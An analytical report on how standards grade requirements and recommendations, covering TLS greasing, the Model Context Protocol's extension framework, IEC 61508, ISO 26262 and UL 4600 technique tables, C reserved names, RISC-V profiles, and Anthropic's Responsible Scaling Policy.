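Benjamin's remedy for TLS is to simulate the use of new options with reserved dummy values that will never have a meaning, including sixteen for encryption methods and sixteen for extensions. A client MAY add one or more of them at random to the list of options it offers. A correct server ignores them as it would any unknown value, while a faulty one fails immediately, ideally before its maker has shipped many copies. If a server selects a dummy value, the client has to end the connection. Benjamin also says that a client SHOULD NOT retry without the dummies after a failure, because users would then never notice the faulty server and nobody would fix it.

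Thomson and Pauly call this technique, known as greasing, superficial because it shows only that a server ignores something meaningless and exercises little of what a real extension needs. It worked in some cases with TLS, but its value elsewhere is unproven. It can't help against firewalls that block unknown features on purpose. The same concern applies to safety features that firms rarely use. If a protocol for AI agents had an optional message for stopping an agent, and nobody sent one until an emergency, users would have little reason to expect it to work. They would need regular drills with real stop messages.

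### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP client is part of an application, such as a chat or coding assistant, and an MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a customer database. When the model decides to use a tool, the client sends the request and the server carries it out. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported that the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, were downloaded over 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of 2026.

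*Understanding MCP Extensions* (2026), a post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, describes the core specification as the minimum that a client and server need to work together. Extensions are optional additions to it. MCP Apps, the first official extension, lets a server send an interactive chart or form instead of plain text. Others cover long-running tasks, event notifications and company control over who may log in to what. Alexander (2025) proposed the extensions framework in *Extensions*, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP-2133), and deliberately kept it simple. The framework became an official part of the protocol on 28 July 2026, by which time many programs were already negotiating extensions informally.

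Each extension has an identifier made of a prefix and a name, such as io.modelcontextprotocol/ui for MCP Apps. The project's own extensions use its prefix, and other developers use a domain name they own, as Saint-Andre and colleagues recommended for private names. The identifier stays the same when an extension moves from experimental to stable, so programs do not have to be changed to recognize a new one. Packages that contain experimental extensions must carry a warning in their names, but those names never appear in the messages. The letter X is still used in one kind of label, and there it does not reliably mean "unofficial". An experimental extension for file uploads marks certain data with "x-mcp-file", following the pattern of "x-mcp-header", which is already in the main specification.

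### An exchange in which only the client has the extension

Suppose a desktop assistant supports the MCP Apps extension, but the server for a company's order database does not recognize it. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the two communicate as follows.

1. The client can ask the server what it supports, and every server has to answer this question. The reply lists protocol versions and capabilities. It doesn't mention MCP Apps, so the client treats the extension as unsupported. The client may also skip this step and go straight to the next.
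2. The client asks the server to run its order-search tool. The request states the protocol version and the client's own capabilities, including the identifier for MCP Apps and a setting for the type of page it can display.
3. The server checks the version. If it can't use that version, it returns an error that lists the ones it can. Otherwise it skips the unfamiliar identifier, runs the search and returns the orders as text.
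4. The client displays the text. The user gets a plain list of orders where another server might have sent a chart to filter.

The Model Context Protocol specification says that when only one side supports an extension, the supporting side MUST either revert to core behaviour or reject the request with an appropriate error. The other side only has to ignore the extension.

When the client lacks an extension that the server supports, the server should adapt. A server with MCP Apps should still send meaningful text to a client that can't display a chart. But text isn't always a substitute. A client without the file-upload extension can't send a large PDF, so the server should leave the upload tool off its list or offer another version, perhaps one that accepts a link to a file already online.

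Earlier versions of MCP exchanged capabilities once, in a handshake at the start of a session. Now the client repeats its list of capabilities in every request that depends on it. This makes requests slightly larger, but servers regularly receive unknown identifiers, so any server that can't ignore them will fail early. All extensions also share one field, in line with the advice to have few extension points.

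### Off by default

SDK developers can choose which extensions to support, if any, but each one they support must be off until a programmer switches it on. Alexander states that extensions are "not required for 100% protocol conformance". The current rules, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, keep support optional and extensions off by default at every stage of an extension's life.

The document that defines MCP Apps is conformance-neutral under the deletion test, because removing it would not change which clients and servers conform to the core specification. The core specification's sentence on reverting or rejecting is not neutral, because it places a conditional requirement on any client or server that supports an extension.

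The official Python SDK for the Model Context Protocol enforces some of the separation between the core protocol and extensions in code. An extension can add new tools and request types, but the SDK will not load it if it tries to replace a core one. The SDK's guide, *Extensions*, says that developers who find these limits too tight are writing a fork, a rival version of the protocol.

Leaving extensions off by default protects developers from changes they didn't ask for, but the code for any one extension may rarely run. Sending the extension's identifier with every request, like greasing, tests only whether the recipient can ignore a value it doesn't recognize.

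### From Experimental to Core

The maintainers' later proposal, SEP-3392, dated 25 September 2026, replaced the loose arrangements of SEP-2133 with three defined stages. After these stages, an extension can move into the core specification.

| Stage | Needed to enter | Changes allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A working group or interest group behind it and at least one named maintainer | Anything, at any time |
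| Beta | An accepted proposal that names the destination, Stable or Core, and one reference implementation in an official SDK | Breaking changes, but rarely, in batches and with notice |
| Stable | A second proposal, a client and a server built independently that work together, and a test scenario | Only with a new version of the core protocol |
| Core | A proposal on the same track as any other change to the core, with conformance tests | Those that the core specification allows |

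While an extension is in Beta, its maintainers keep a public list of known implementations and the feedback from them. The Core Maintainers, who have the final say on proposals, can hold a recorded vote to let an extension skip Beta. An extension can also go directly from Beta to Core. A Stable extension can stay Stable permanently, and one made for a single industry probably should.

The evidence for Stable is limited because one client and one server make only a single working pair. If the specification is ambiguous, the two teams may happen to read it the same way or settle the question between themselves, and the next team to build a server could read it differently. The test scenario helps if it covers the ambiguous part. The IETF has also asked for independent implementations before raising a specification's maturity level. A second server would be fairly easy to add for a popular extension,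 but requiring one might delay an extension that serves a small industry.

Developers don't always wait for these steps. Model Context Protocol's *Client Matrix*, a community-kept table, notes that most implementations of the events extension predate its final approval and follow the draft, so they may now need changes. In a post on 10 November 2026, on the same blog as Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), the file-upload group said it had no reference implementation and expected the extension to be stable by the end of the year. Unless the Core Maintainers waive Beta, that leaves about seven weeks for two proposals, a working client and a working server.

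That group also has not decided whether to make one of its safety provisions mandatory, and has asked for comments. Under the draft, a user approves a file transfer before the server specifies the destination, so a malicious server could direct the file to a public address it controls. The draft recommends but does not require that applications accept only destinations on an approved list. The experimental stage is a good time to ask, because a requirement added later would put existing products in breach. In the meantime, early adopters who treat the recommendation as optional have weaker protection.

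Promotion to Core changes what a conformance claim covers. If the maintainers promote an extension in version R, the feature becomes core behaviour for every request that declares R or later, whether or not anybody announces it. It remains an extension in older versions, so a client that supports them should keep announcing it. Developers can postpone the change by staying on an older version. Under the X- convention, no version marked the change, and programs had no reliable way to determine which name other programs supported.

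A core feature can also become an extension. Support for long-running tasks entered the specification in November 2025 as an experimental core feature, and the maintainers moved it to an extension in the July 2026 version. Anyone who had built on the experimental feature had to migrate.

### Breaking changes and identifiers

Alexander and SEP-3392 give opposite rules for breaking changes, which make existing software fail (renaming a field, for example). Under Alexander's rule, a breaking change MUST take a new identifier, so oauth-client-credentials would become oauth-client-credentials-v2. A program that supports only the old identifier doesn't recognize the new one and falls back safely. But every breaking change splits the users, and developers who want to reach everyone have to support both identifiers, much as they had to support both gzip and x-gzip.

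Under SEP-3392, an extension keeps its identifier after a breaking change. For a Stable extension, the protocol version in the request determines which behaviour applies, and changes take effect only when a new core version is released. The maintainers now plan two core versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Experimental and Beta extensions can change between releases, so after a breaking change they should include a revision label in their settings. A program that doesn't recognise the label should leave the extension off. An extension can still be given a new identifier if its old and new behaviour must coexist under one protocol version.

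The new rule is probably an improvement for Stable extensions, since developers can plan around two known dates, but it is riskier than the old rule for extensions at earlier stages. If the author of a Beta extension forgets the label, two programs can announce the same identifier and then misread each other's messages, which a new identifier would have prevented. Software written before the change may not check for a label at all. The current rules reduce the risk by advising anyone who implements an Experimental extension to stick to one exact revision, but this too is only advice.

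### When an option becomes a condition of access

In March 2026 MCP's maintainers called extensions "strictly additive" and wrote that nothing breaks when one side hasn't opted in. A client without an extension still conforms to the protocol, but it may be able to do less, because the side that supports the extension can reject its request. Alexander allowed rejection only if the extension was mandatory, and gave the example of a server that turns away clients without a particular authentication extension. The specification's sentence on rejection omits this condition. In practice, whoever runs the server decides which extensions are mandatory there.

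The Python guide states that an extension "must not be the only way the server is usable", yet the "buy" tool in its example shop returns an error to any client that hasn't declared a receipts extension. Such a client can still connect and see the list of tools but can't buy anything, so the shop is not usable in the ordinary sense, even though the client conforms fully to MCP.

If a few popular servers all required the same extension, client makers would have to support it, so an extension labelled optional in the specification would be mandatory in practice.

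Security is a good reason to refuse a connection when the other side lacks an extension. Benjamin points out that when a program responds to an error by trying again with a new feature switched off, an attacker who causes the error can silently disable the feature. Similarly, if a server asks for strong authentication but accepts a weaker kind from any client that claims to lack it, an attacker only has to make that claim. A program can therefore fall back when the missing extension adds convenience, but should usually refuse when it protects somebody. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced that MCP's extension for central control of logins was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. A company that adopts it to keep out unapproved applications has good reason to reject clients without it. Leaving authentication optional also has risks, and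 scans of the internet have found MCP servers with none at all.

### The complaint about fragmentation

Arcade, a company that sells a gateway between MCP clients and servers, argues that the framework gives developers an ever-growing list of combinations to support. Its example is a tool that drafts an email and uses MCP Apps to show the user an editable preview with a send button. The tool works in one assistant, but users of another that lacks the extension never see the draft before it is sent, and they complain to the developer, who can't change the client. Arcade also expects the makers of popular clients to publish incompatible extensions for the same purpose, such as remembering facts about a user, so that tool developers would have to support each one.

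Arcade sells a product as the solution and overstates part of its case. It describes ten clients and ten servers as a big matrix, but a server doesn't need separate code for each client. The server reads the list of extensions in the request and needs one fallback for each extension it uses, provided the extensions don't interact. Arcade also complained that authors could ship breaking changes daily and that identifiers would change each time. That complaint predates SEP-3392, which stopped both for Stable extensions.

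The email example is harder to resolve. The preview is a safety check because it lets a person read what an AI system has written before it is sent. A server that falls back to plain text and then sends the email has dropped the check, though it may have followed every rule in the specification. It should at least return the draft as text and wait for the user's approval, or refuse to send. A gateway can't restore the preview either if the user's client can't display it.

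The MCP maintainers argue that the alternatives to extensions are worse. Many working products depend on the core, so the maintainers want to try out new features without disrupting it. Review by the Core Maintainers often takes months, and Alexander wanted extensions to develop without that delay. He grouped related extensions in shared repositories, each with its own maintainers, partly to stop people from solving the same problem in incompatible ways. The maintainers also encourage developers to implement the official extensions, and they treat wide adoption of an extension as a sign that it may belong in the core. By March 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and VS Code all supported MCP Apps. Client makers were already adding private features before the extension framework existed, and a public identifier at least lets other programs detect a feature.

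That answer deals better with the burden of experiments than with uneven support. The software company Blues maintains *canimcp*, a compatibility table with dated evidence for each entry, because it considers the official list of clients too coarse and hard to maintain. Rival memory extensions would also remain a problem, because anybody can publish one under their own domain name, and the shared repositories hold only official and experimental extensions.

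Arcade's most useful safety suggestion, which doesn't depend on its product, is to keep essential controls, such as a filter that removes personal data, out of extensions and run them on the operator's own system. There they apply to every request, whatever the client supports. This works for any control that one side can carry out alone. The email preview needs the client's support, so a developer who considers it essential has to require the extension for access and accept losing some users.

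## Graded recommendations in safety engineering

Protocol designers can mostly manage with two grades, a requirement and a recommendation, because they know fairly exactly what the program at the other end needs. Committees that write safety standards for machines know much less about the products their readers will build, and a method that is essential in one product can be a waste of money in another. A mathematical proof that software matches its specification might be worth a year's work for a reactor's emergency shutdown, but not for a garage door. If a committee required the proof everywhere, makers of garage doors would ignore the standard, but if it only permitted the proof, the reactor's builders could skip it without explanation. These committees therefore grade each method separately for each level of risk. They also expect engineers to record their reasons for departing from a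 strong recommendation, which Bradner's definition of SHOULD does not require.

### How much risk a function must remove

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly. For example, a sensor and a valve may keep a tank from bursting. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the functions that must reduce risk the most.

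Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years. If the owner can tolerate this only once in 10,000 years, the safeguards have to make it 2,000 times rarer. One electronic function could do that by failing on no more than one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. The owner could instead combine a SIL 2 function that fails once in 100 demands with a different safeguard that fails once in 20, since 100 × 20 = 2,000, provided the two fail independently.

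Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from records of how often parts break. Software fails because of people's mistakes rather than wear, and testing can rarely show that no serious mistakes remain. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, explains that to be 95% confident that software fails less than p times an hour, a team has to run it for about 3/p hours without a failure. A SIL 3 function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, so the test would last 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three years, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Because nobody can measure the result, IEC 61508 grades the methods that software developers use.

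### The tables in IEC 61508

Part 2 of the standard covers hardware and Part 3 covers software. Both have annexes full of tables, with a technique in each row and a SIL in each column. The cells contain these grades:

| Grade | Meaning | What the engineer explains in writing |
|---|---|---|
| M (hardware only) | Mandatory | Nothing, because no departure is allowed |
| HR | Highly recommended | Why the technique was left out |
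| R | Recommended | Nothing, if another technique does a similar job |
| — | No recommendation either way | Nothing |
| NR | Not recommended | Why the technique was used |

A few rows show how the grades change with the level:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document each step of hardware development | M | M | M | M |
| Divide hardware into modules of limited size | HR | HR | HR | HR |
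| Specify software with semi-formal methods, such as diagrams that follow fixed rules | R | R | HR | HR |
| Specify software with formal (mathematical) methods | — | R | R | HR |
| Use artificial intelligence to correct faults | — | NR | NR | NR |

A technique can keep its grade and still become more demanding. Engineers must divide hardware into modules at every SIL, but the required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. For software, an informative annex describes three levels of rigour, which are reproduced in The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023). The lowest level is testing by judgement, the next is testing against an objective target, such as a percentage of the code covered, and the highest includes methods such as formal proof. The annex suggests the lowest level for SILs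 1 and 2, the middle one for SIL 3 where it is available, and the highest available for SIL 4.

The assessor's independence is also graded. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, but the assessor should come from an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SILs 2 and 3, the choice between two degrees of independence depends partly on how new the design and technology are. A SIL 2 project using a neural network for the first time would probably need assessors from a separate department, while one with a familiar design might need only an independent colleague.

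### Recording a departure

The duty to explain a departure is stricter for hardware than for software. According to Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, an engineer who leaves out a highly recommended technique from certain hardware tables "shall" detail the rationale. These table entries therefore affect conformance even though they are only recommendations, as do the controls in ISO/IEC 42001.

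The software part requires engineers to select techniques appropriate to the SIL, but its tables only recommend which ones. The annexes also recommend that the engineer explain any departure from an HR or NR entry during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. Although this explanation is only recommended, another clause requires a justification for the chosen techniques even when the engineer follows every entry, so a team with no written reasons would fail anyway. Planning is the right time for the discussion because resolving an assessor's objection may take a year once the software is finished, instead of a few meetings.

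The 61508 Association's guide lets a developer replace the suggested techniques with others that "meet the spirit" of the standard, but the assessor should check that they suit the SIL. Omron says that the software tables are not checklists that can guarantee safety. The right choice also depends on factors such as the size of the application and how well the developers know the technique.

### The entry on artificial intelligence

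The 2010 edition of Part 3 makes no recommendation on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and advises against it at SILs 2 to 4. Read literally, the entry covers only the use of AI to correct faults while a system runs, but readers usually take it more broadly. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about driverless trains, treat it as the standard's guidance on AI in general, as does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post for Analog Devices. The post gives complexity as one of the main objections to AI, but it also quotes a more hopeful line from Part 7, that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

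The broad reading has some merit. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers can mostly check older, symbolic AI by standard methods because it works by explicit reasoning, but that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle a trained network whose inner workings nobody can analyse. The advice against AI therefore makes more sense for today's learned systems than for the symbolic programs that dominated the field's first few decades.

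A third edition is nearly finished. Voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists the significant changes to Part 3, including new rules for software tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The list does not mention the AI entry, which suggests that the entry is still there, though such a list could easily omit a change to one row. The annex with the main tables was still normative in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft that national committees voted on.

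The new edition changes which AI systems the standard covers. The 2025 draft of Part 1 (BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*) sorts AI software into classes according to how far existing safety methods can deal with it. The draft covers the first class without further conditions, and the second only with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list the third class. The draft of Part 3 was less clear, because the scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* names the second and third classes together without conditions. IEC (2026) describes the final change to Part 1 only as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance. An engineer who wants to use AI at SIL 2 will therefore have to check the software's class first, and will probably still have to explain why an entry marked NR does not rule it out.

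### ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D (the letters stand for automotive safety integrity level), with D for the most serious hazards. It marks a method "++" if it is highly recommended, "+" if it is recommended, and "o" if the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of how the standard applies to machine learning, counts 75 techniques in the part on software. Three of them are ways to check a unit of code:

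| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

In a walk-through, the author informally leads colleagues through the code. An inspection is stricter, with a checklist and a record of every finding. The walk-through's rating falls at higher levels because an inspection does the same job better, so the "o" at ASIL D is not a warning against walk-throughs. ISO 26262 has no equivalent of NR. The Analog Devices post, written before the second edition of 2018, reported that the standard did not mention AI, although new cars already seemed to use it widely.

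An engineer's freedom to choose methods depends on how the rows are numbered. Rows numbered 1, 2, 3 are consecutive entries, and the engineer applies every one that has a + or ++ at the relevant level. An engineer who replaces one with an unlisted method has to explain why the replacement still satisfies the requirement that the table supports. Rows numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternative entries. The engineer picks a suitable combination of these, which can include unlisted methods, and should prefer methods with higher grades. The engineer has to show in a written rationale that the combination satisfies the requirement, and sometimes a single method is enough. The three methods above are alternative entries, so none is compulsory, even at ASIL D.

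Under IEC 61508, an engineer explains why any highly recommended technique was left out. For alternative entries in ISO 26262, the engineer instead justifies the chosen set of methods as a whole, even if every method in it comes from the table.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that many of the techniques for single units of code still apply to components that learn from data, but most of the highly recommended ones that apply do so at the lower ASILs. The techniques also favour languages such as C, in which a programmer writes out each step. A team that uses machine learning therefore has more to explain at the higher levels, where mistakes do the most harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviewed each requirement in the software part of the standard and suggested accommodations where one did not fit. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road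 vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard first published in April 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe to deploy. UL 4600 grades points in that argument, whereas the other two standards grade engineering methods. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) describes a few specific pieces of work as required, such as a hazard log, but the standard prescribes no overall design process.

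Each clause contains a requirement followed by prompt elements, which are points for the safety case to address. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives two examples: lightning that strikes a moving vehicle, and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. The prompts have four grades:

| Grade | Can the developer deviate? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
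| Mandatory | No | None |
| Required | Rarely | The prompt is incompatible with this vehicle, for example because it concerns a technology the vehicle lacks |
| Highly recommended | Yes | A recorded reason why the safety case is sound without it |
| Recommended | Yes | None needed |

The first two grades have easily confused names, and both are requirements in the ordinary sense. The difference is that a developer can deviate from a "required" prompt if it makes no sense for the vehicle. Cost does not justify deviating from either grade.

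Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that people see 281 pages and assume they must do everything in them, when they only have to do what matters for their vehicle. The prompts are meant to keep people from overlooking something that matters. This suits a young technology, because a prompt about seeing dark objects on dark roads applies whether the vehicle uses cameras, radar or something that nobody has invented yet.

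### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a team builds a camera system that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake for them. The hazard analysis assigns the system to ASIL B. The detector is a neural network with 20 million weights, which are numbers adjusted by training on example pictures. Inspection has a "++" at ASIL B, but the team wants to omit it for the weights.

The record might contain five items:

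| Item | A version an assessor could accept | A version that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| What is omitted | Inspection of the trained weights only | Inspection of the whole detector, including code that people can read |
| Why | Nobody can tell what the network does by reading 20 million numbers | Inspection would delay the launch |
| What replaces it | 30,000 separate encounters with pedestrians, chosen by people outside the team, with no misses allowed | A large number of pictures from the drives that supplied the training data |
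| What remains uncovered | Rare scenes, for which a radar with conventional software can also trigger the brakes | "The remaining risk is low" |
| How long it holds | Until the team retrains the network | No limit stated |

The first item matters because most of a learned system is ordinary software. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, says developers should treat building the model and the training algorithm as conventional engineering. The draft also supports the team's reasoning that the structure of trained software is not visible, so nobody can know how much of it the tests have covered, and static analysis (examining a program without running it) can't make up for this.

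An assessor can check the replacement with Ladkin's arithmetic, counting encounters instead of hours. If the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After 30,000 encounters with no misses, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. A single miss would weaken the claim to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 47,000 encounters in total to restore it. If the 30,000 encounters were video frames of only 300 people, the assessor should probably count 300, and the team could then claim only a miss rate below about one in 100.

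The assessor should also ask where the target of one in 10,000 came from, since the table does not give a target. The radar might help justify it. If the radar misses one pedestrian in 100, the two together would miss one in a million, but only if their misses are independent. They may not be, because a child who steps out from between parked cars may be hidden from both.

Even a good test record can later prove inadequate, because it covers only the conditions that were tested. A team that tested a car in Spain could not use the record to sell the car in Finland, where snow changes what pedestrians wear and how they look against the road.

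Following the table can be worse than departing from it. Branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes in the code that the tests exercise, also has a "++" at ASIL B. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture and makes hardly any decisions, so a handful of pictures could bring coverage to 100%. The team could get a perfect score on a highly recommended method and learn almost nothing about whether the detector recognizes pedestrians. An assessor who works down the table would question the omitted inspection but might accept the coverage figure.

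At SIL 2 or above, an assessor who reads the AI entry in IEC 61508 broadly would also expect the team to justify using a neural network at all. Under UL 4600, the team would spend less effort on its choice of methods and more on particular hazards, such as pedestrians in unusual clothing.

### How assessors use the grades

Graded tables can stay in use for a long time because a team can adopt a new method without waiting for the committee. IEC 61508's tables date from 2010, but engineers are free to use testing methods that did not exist then. This only works if assessors judge a team's reasons for departing from the tables on their merits. Assessors could instead treat every HR as a requirement and every NR as a ban, or accept poor reasons. Firms rarely publish their rationales, and nobody seems to have counted how many rationales assessors reject. The available evidence comes from guides,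 commercial material and expert opinion, and more of it suggests that assessors are strict than that they are lenient.

The 61508 Association's guide shows how advice can become a requirement in practice. IEC 61508's scale of rigour is informal and appears in an informative annex, with a warning against applying it simplistically. In the guide's list of things for an assessor to check, the rigour of a team's techniques "shall at the very least match" that scale. The guide also says that the annexes of technique tables "shall be followed", although it still asks for arguments that the choice is appropriate and allows alternatives. It carries a disclaimer that it is only guidance, but a developer who expects an assessment under this scheme would be sensible to treat the scale as a requirement. The guide has a good reason to be specific, since it was intended to provide a shared interpretation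 that did not depend on one assessor's preferences.

A table in EN 50716, the current European standard for railway software, makes no recommendation on AI and machine learning for software with the lowest safety demands and marks them as "not recommended" at every SIL. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software*, which advertises a white paper, says that the table "prohibits" them as part of the software's architecture at any SIL. A supplier may use a technique that is "not recommended" if it records a rationale, but a supplier who believes the technique is prohibited will never write one. Some readers seem to have also applied the entry to AI tools that help people write or test software. CENELEC's draft amendment is meant to correct such "misunderstandings" and states that the table is not directly applicable to these tools.

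Cost also gives firms a reason to keep using listed methods. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers of SIL 3 devices write a manual of methods that suit their products and have an outside assessor certify it, rather than arguing for their methods from scratch each time. Adopting a new technique means revising that manual, so a firm may stay with a listed method that it considers second-best.

There is less evidence that assessors accept weak reasons. This could happen under UL 4600, because the independent assessor can be an employee of the developer and the company need not announce the result. Koopman encouraged developers to use outside firms, and said that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any assessor has approved a bad safety case.

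Ladkin argued in 2010 that the entries in IEC 61508's tables were too vague to check, since "formal methods" alone covers hundreds of techniques. A team that proved its whole design correct and a team that ran one tool over one page of its design could both claim to have followed the same entry. He also reported some consensus among experts that following the tables has no demonstrable connection with software quality. A few companies could show very good results from their own methods, but those results also depended on their culture and on keeping the same staff.

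If Ladkin is right, an assessor has no firm basis for judging whether a substitute is as good as the listed method. He proposed requiring teams to name the exact technique and tool they used and state which property of the software it had established. The same requirement would improve the pedestrian detector's record and expose the empty coverage figure.

CENELEC's committee has been more cautious. Its draft amendment adds guidance on AI but leaves the grades unchanged, which the committee justifies by the railway industry's lack of mature, widely accepted standards for verifying learned software. Until such standards exist, a railway engineer can still try to justify using learned software in a safety function, but will have to persuade an assessor without an agreed method to cite.

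## Statements about future directions

A committee that isn't ready to set a requirement can tell readers what it expects to require later. Annex A of the logging standard does this in one sentence about tamper-proof logs, and deleting it would not change which operators conform. Some text about later versions does restrict what people can build today, although many readers assume that none of it does. Even text that restricts nothing can affect how firms spend money and how long a government waits to legislate.

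### Reserved names in C

The standard for the C programming language, ISO/IEC 9899, has one clause on future directions for the language and another for its library, the ready-made functions that come with a compiler. The language clause consists mostly of warnings. The first C standard, of 1989, listed an old way of defining functions as obsolescent, meaning that a later version might drop it. This warning did not affect conformance, and compilers had to accept the old form until C23, published in 2024, removed it.

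The library clause has more force. In the 2011 version, it states that the committee may add functions whose names begin with "str", "mem" or "wcs" followed by a lower-case letter. A separate clause already reserves all of those names. If a programmer gives one of them to a function that the whole program can use, the standard no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. A game developer who names such a function "strength" has broken a rule, although no version of C has ever had a standard function with that name. Without the clause on future directions, the name would be allowed, so the clause fails the deletion test.

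In return, the committee can safely add new functions. When C23 added "strdup", which copies a piece of text, no program that obeyed the old rule could have had a different function with that name. But the rule also covered thousands of names the committee will never use, and C23 relaxed it. A programmer may now use such a name until a compiler or a later standard provides a function with that name. The game developer's program conforms today but could break after an upgrade.

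### Options with a forecast

RISC-V is an open specification of the instructions that a processor can carry out. Chip designers can add many extensions to the basic set, so RISC-V also publishes profiles, which list the extensions that software makers can rely on. RVA23, a profile ratified in 2024 for processors that run general-purpose operating systems, sorts its optional extensions by what the authors expect to happen to them:

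| Type of option | Expected future |
|---|---|
| Localized | Stays optional because countries differ, for example over encryption methods |
| Development | Becomes mandatory in a later profile |
| Expansion | Stays optional because it is costly and many products don't need it |
| Transitory | Undecided: it may become mandatory, become an expansion option or disappear |

A chip with none of these options still conforms to RVA23, but the categories matter to a designer planning the next chip. One development option, Zacas, lets a processor compare a value in memory with an expected value and replace it in a single step. A designer who leaves Zacas out can still claim conformance to RVA23 but is warned that the same design may not meet a later profile. The warning is valuable because chips take years to develop. A later profile also has its own name, so a new requirement can't make an old claim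 of conformance false.

The transitory category explicitly marks matters that are still undecided. Annex A of the logging standard doesn't separate these from decided matters, so its phrase "may call for" could describe a settled plan or one member's suggestion. An operator pricing a tamper-proof store would want to know which.

### OpenAgenet's evolution directions

Another problem is that developers of AI infrastructure often describe planned features as if they already worked. Xu (2026) tries to prevent this in *OpenAgenet*, a manual for a system through which agents and tools from different organisations can register and find one another. The manual separates five kinds of content: facts supported by code and by checks on a running system, requirements, behaviour of the reference implementation, recommendations, and "evolution directions" that nobody has implemented yet. It uses capitalised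 words such as MUST only for confirmed requirements.

For example, OpenAgenet has a Root platform, which checks descriptions of agents and tools before publishing them. Coordination among several Root platforms is a direction for future development. The feature does not exist yet, so a developer who can't get two Root platforms to work together has not found a bug, and a seller can't accurately advertise it as available.

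Xu also distinguishes four feature states that people often confuse: implemented, passed a fixed test, verified in an isolated environment, and running in production. One successful health check is not enough to move a feature to a higher state. The November 2026 edition describes the code as of 12 November, so readers can tell how old each status is.

Those rules are much stricter about current features than about future ones. The label for an evolution direction means that readers should not treat the feature as a current capability, but its definition does not require an owner, a date or a likely destination. A RISC-V designer knows that a development option should become mandatory, and an MCP extension entering Beta must have a named destination, but an OpenAgenet developer learns from the label only that the feature isn't there.

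### Anthropic's commitments, goals and recommendations

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers of the most capable AI models explain how they will manage severe risks. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text, so whether a statement is a commitment or a hope depends heavily on its wording.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time, and turned some of those safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower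 any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic's reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on Anthropic's policy page in early December, therefore contains text of several strengths:

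| Kind of text | Example | If Anthropic departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural commitment | Publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months | It breaches the policy |
| Conditional commitment | Delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | It breaches the policy, provided the condition holds |
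| Roadmap goal | Create central records of all critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027 | It has to report the failure |
| Industry-wide recommendation | Protect the most capable models at roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a think tank | It discusses the gap in a Risk Report, where relevant |

The goals are on a separate page, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments". They are not quite conformance-neutral, because the policy requires each Risk Report to cover any goal that the company failed to meet. Anthropic would breach the policy if it missed a goal and didn't report it, and deleting the goal would remove that duty. The goal therefore fails the deletion test, although the only duty attached to it is to be open about the result.

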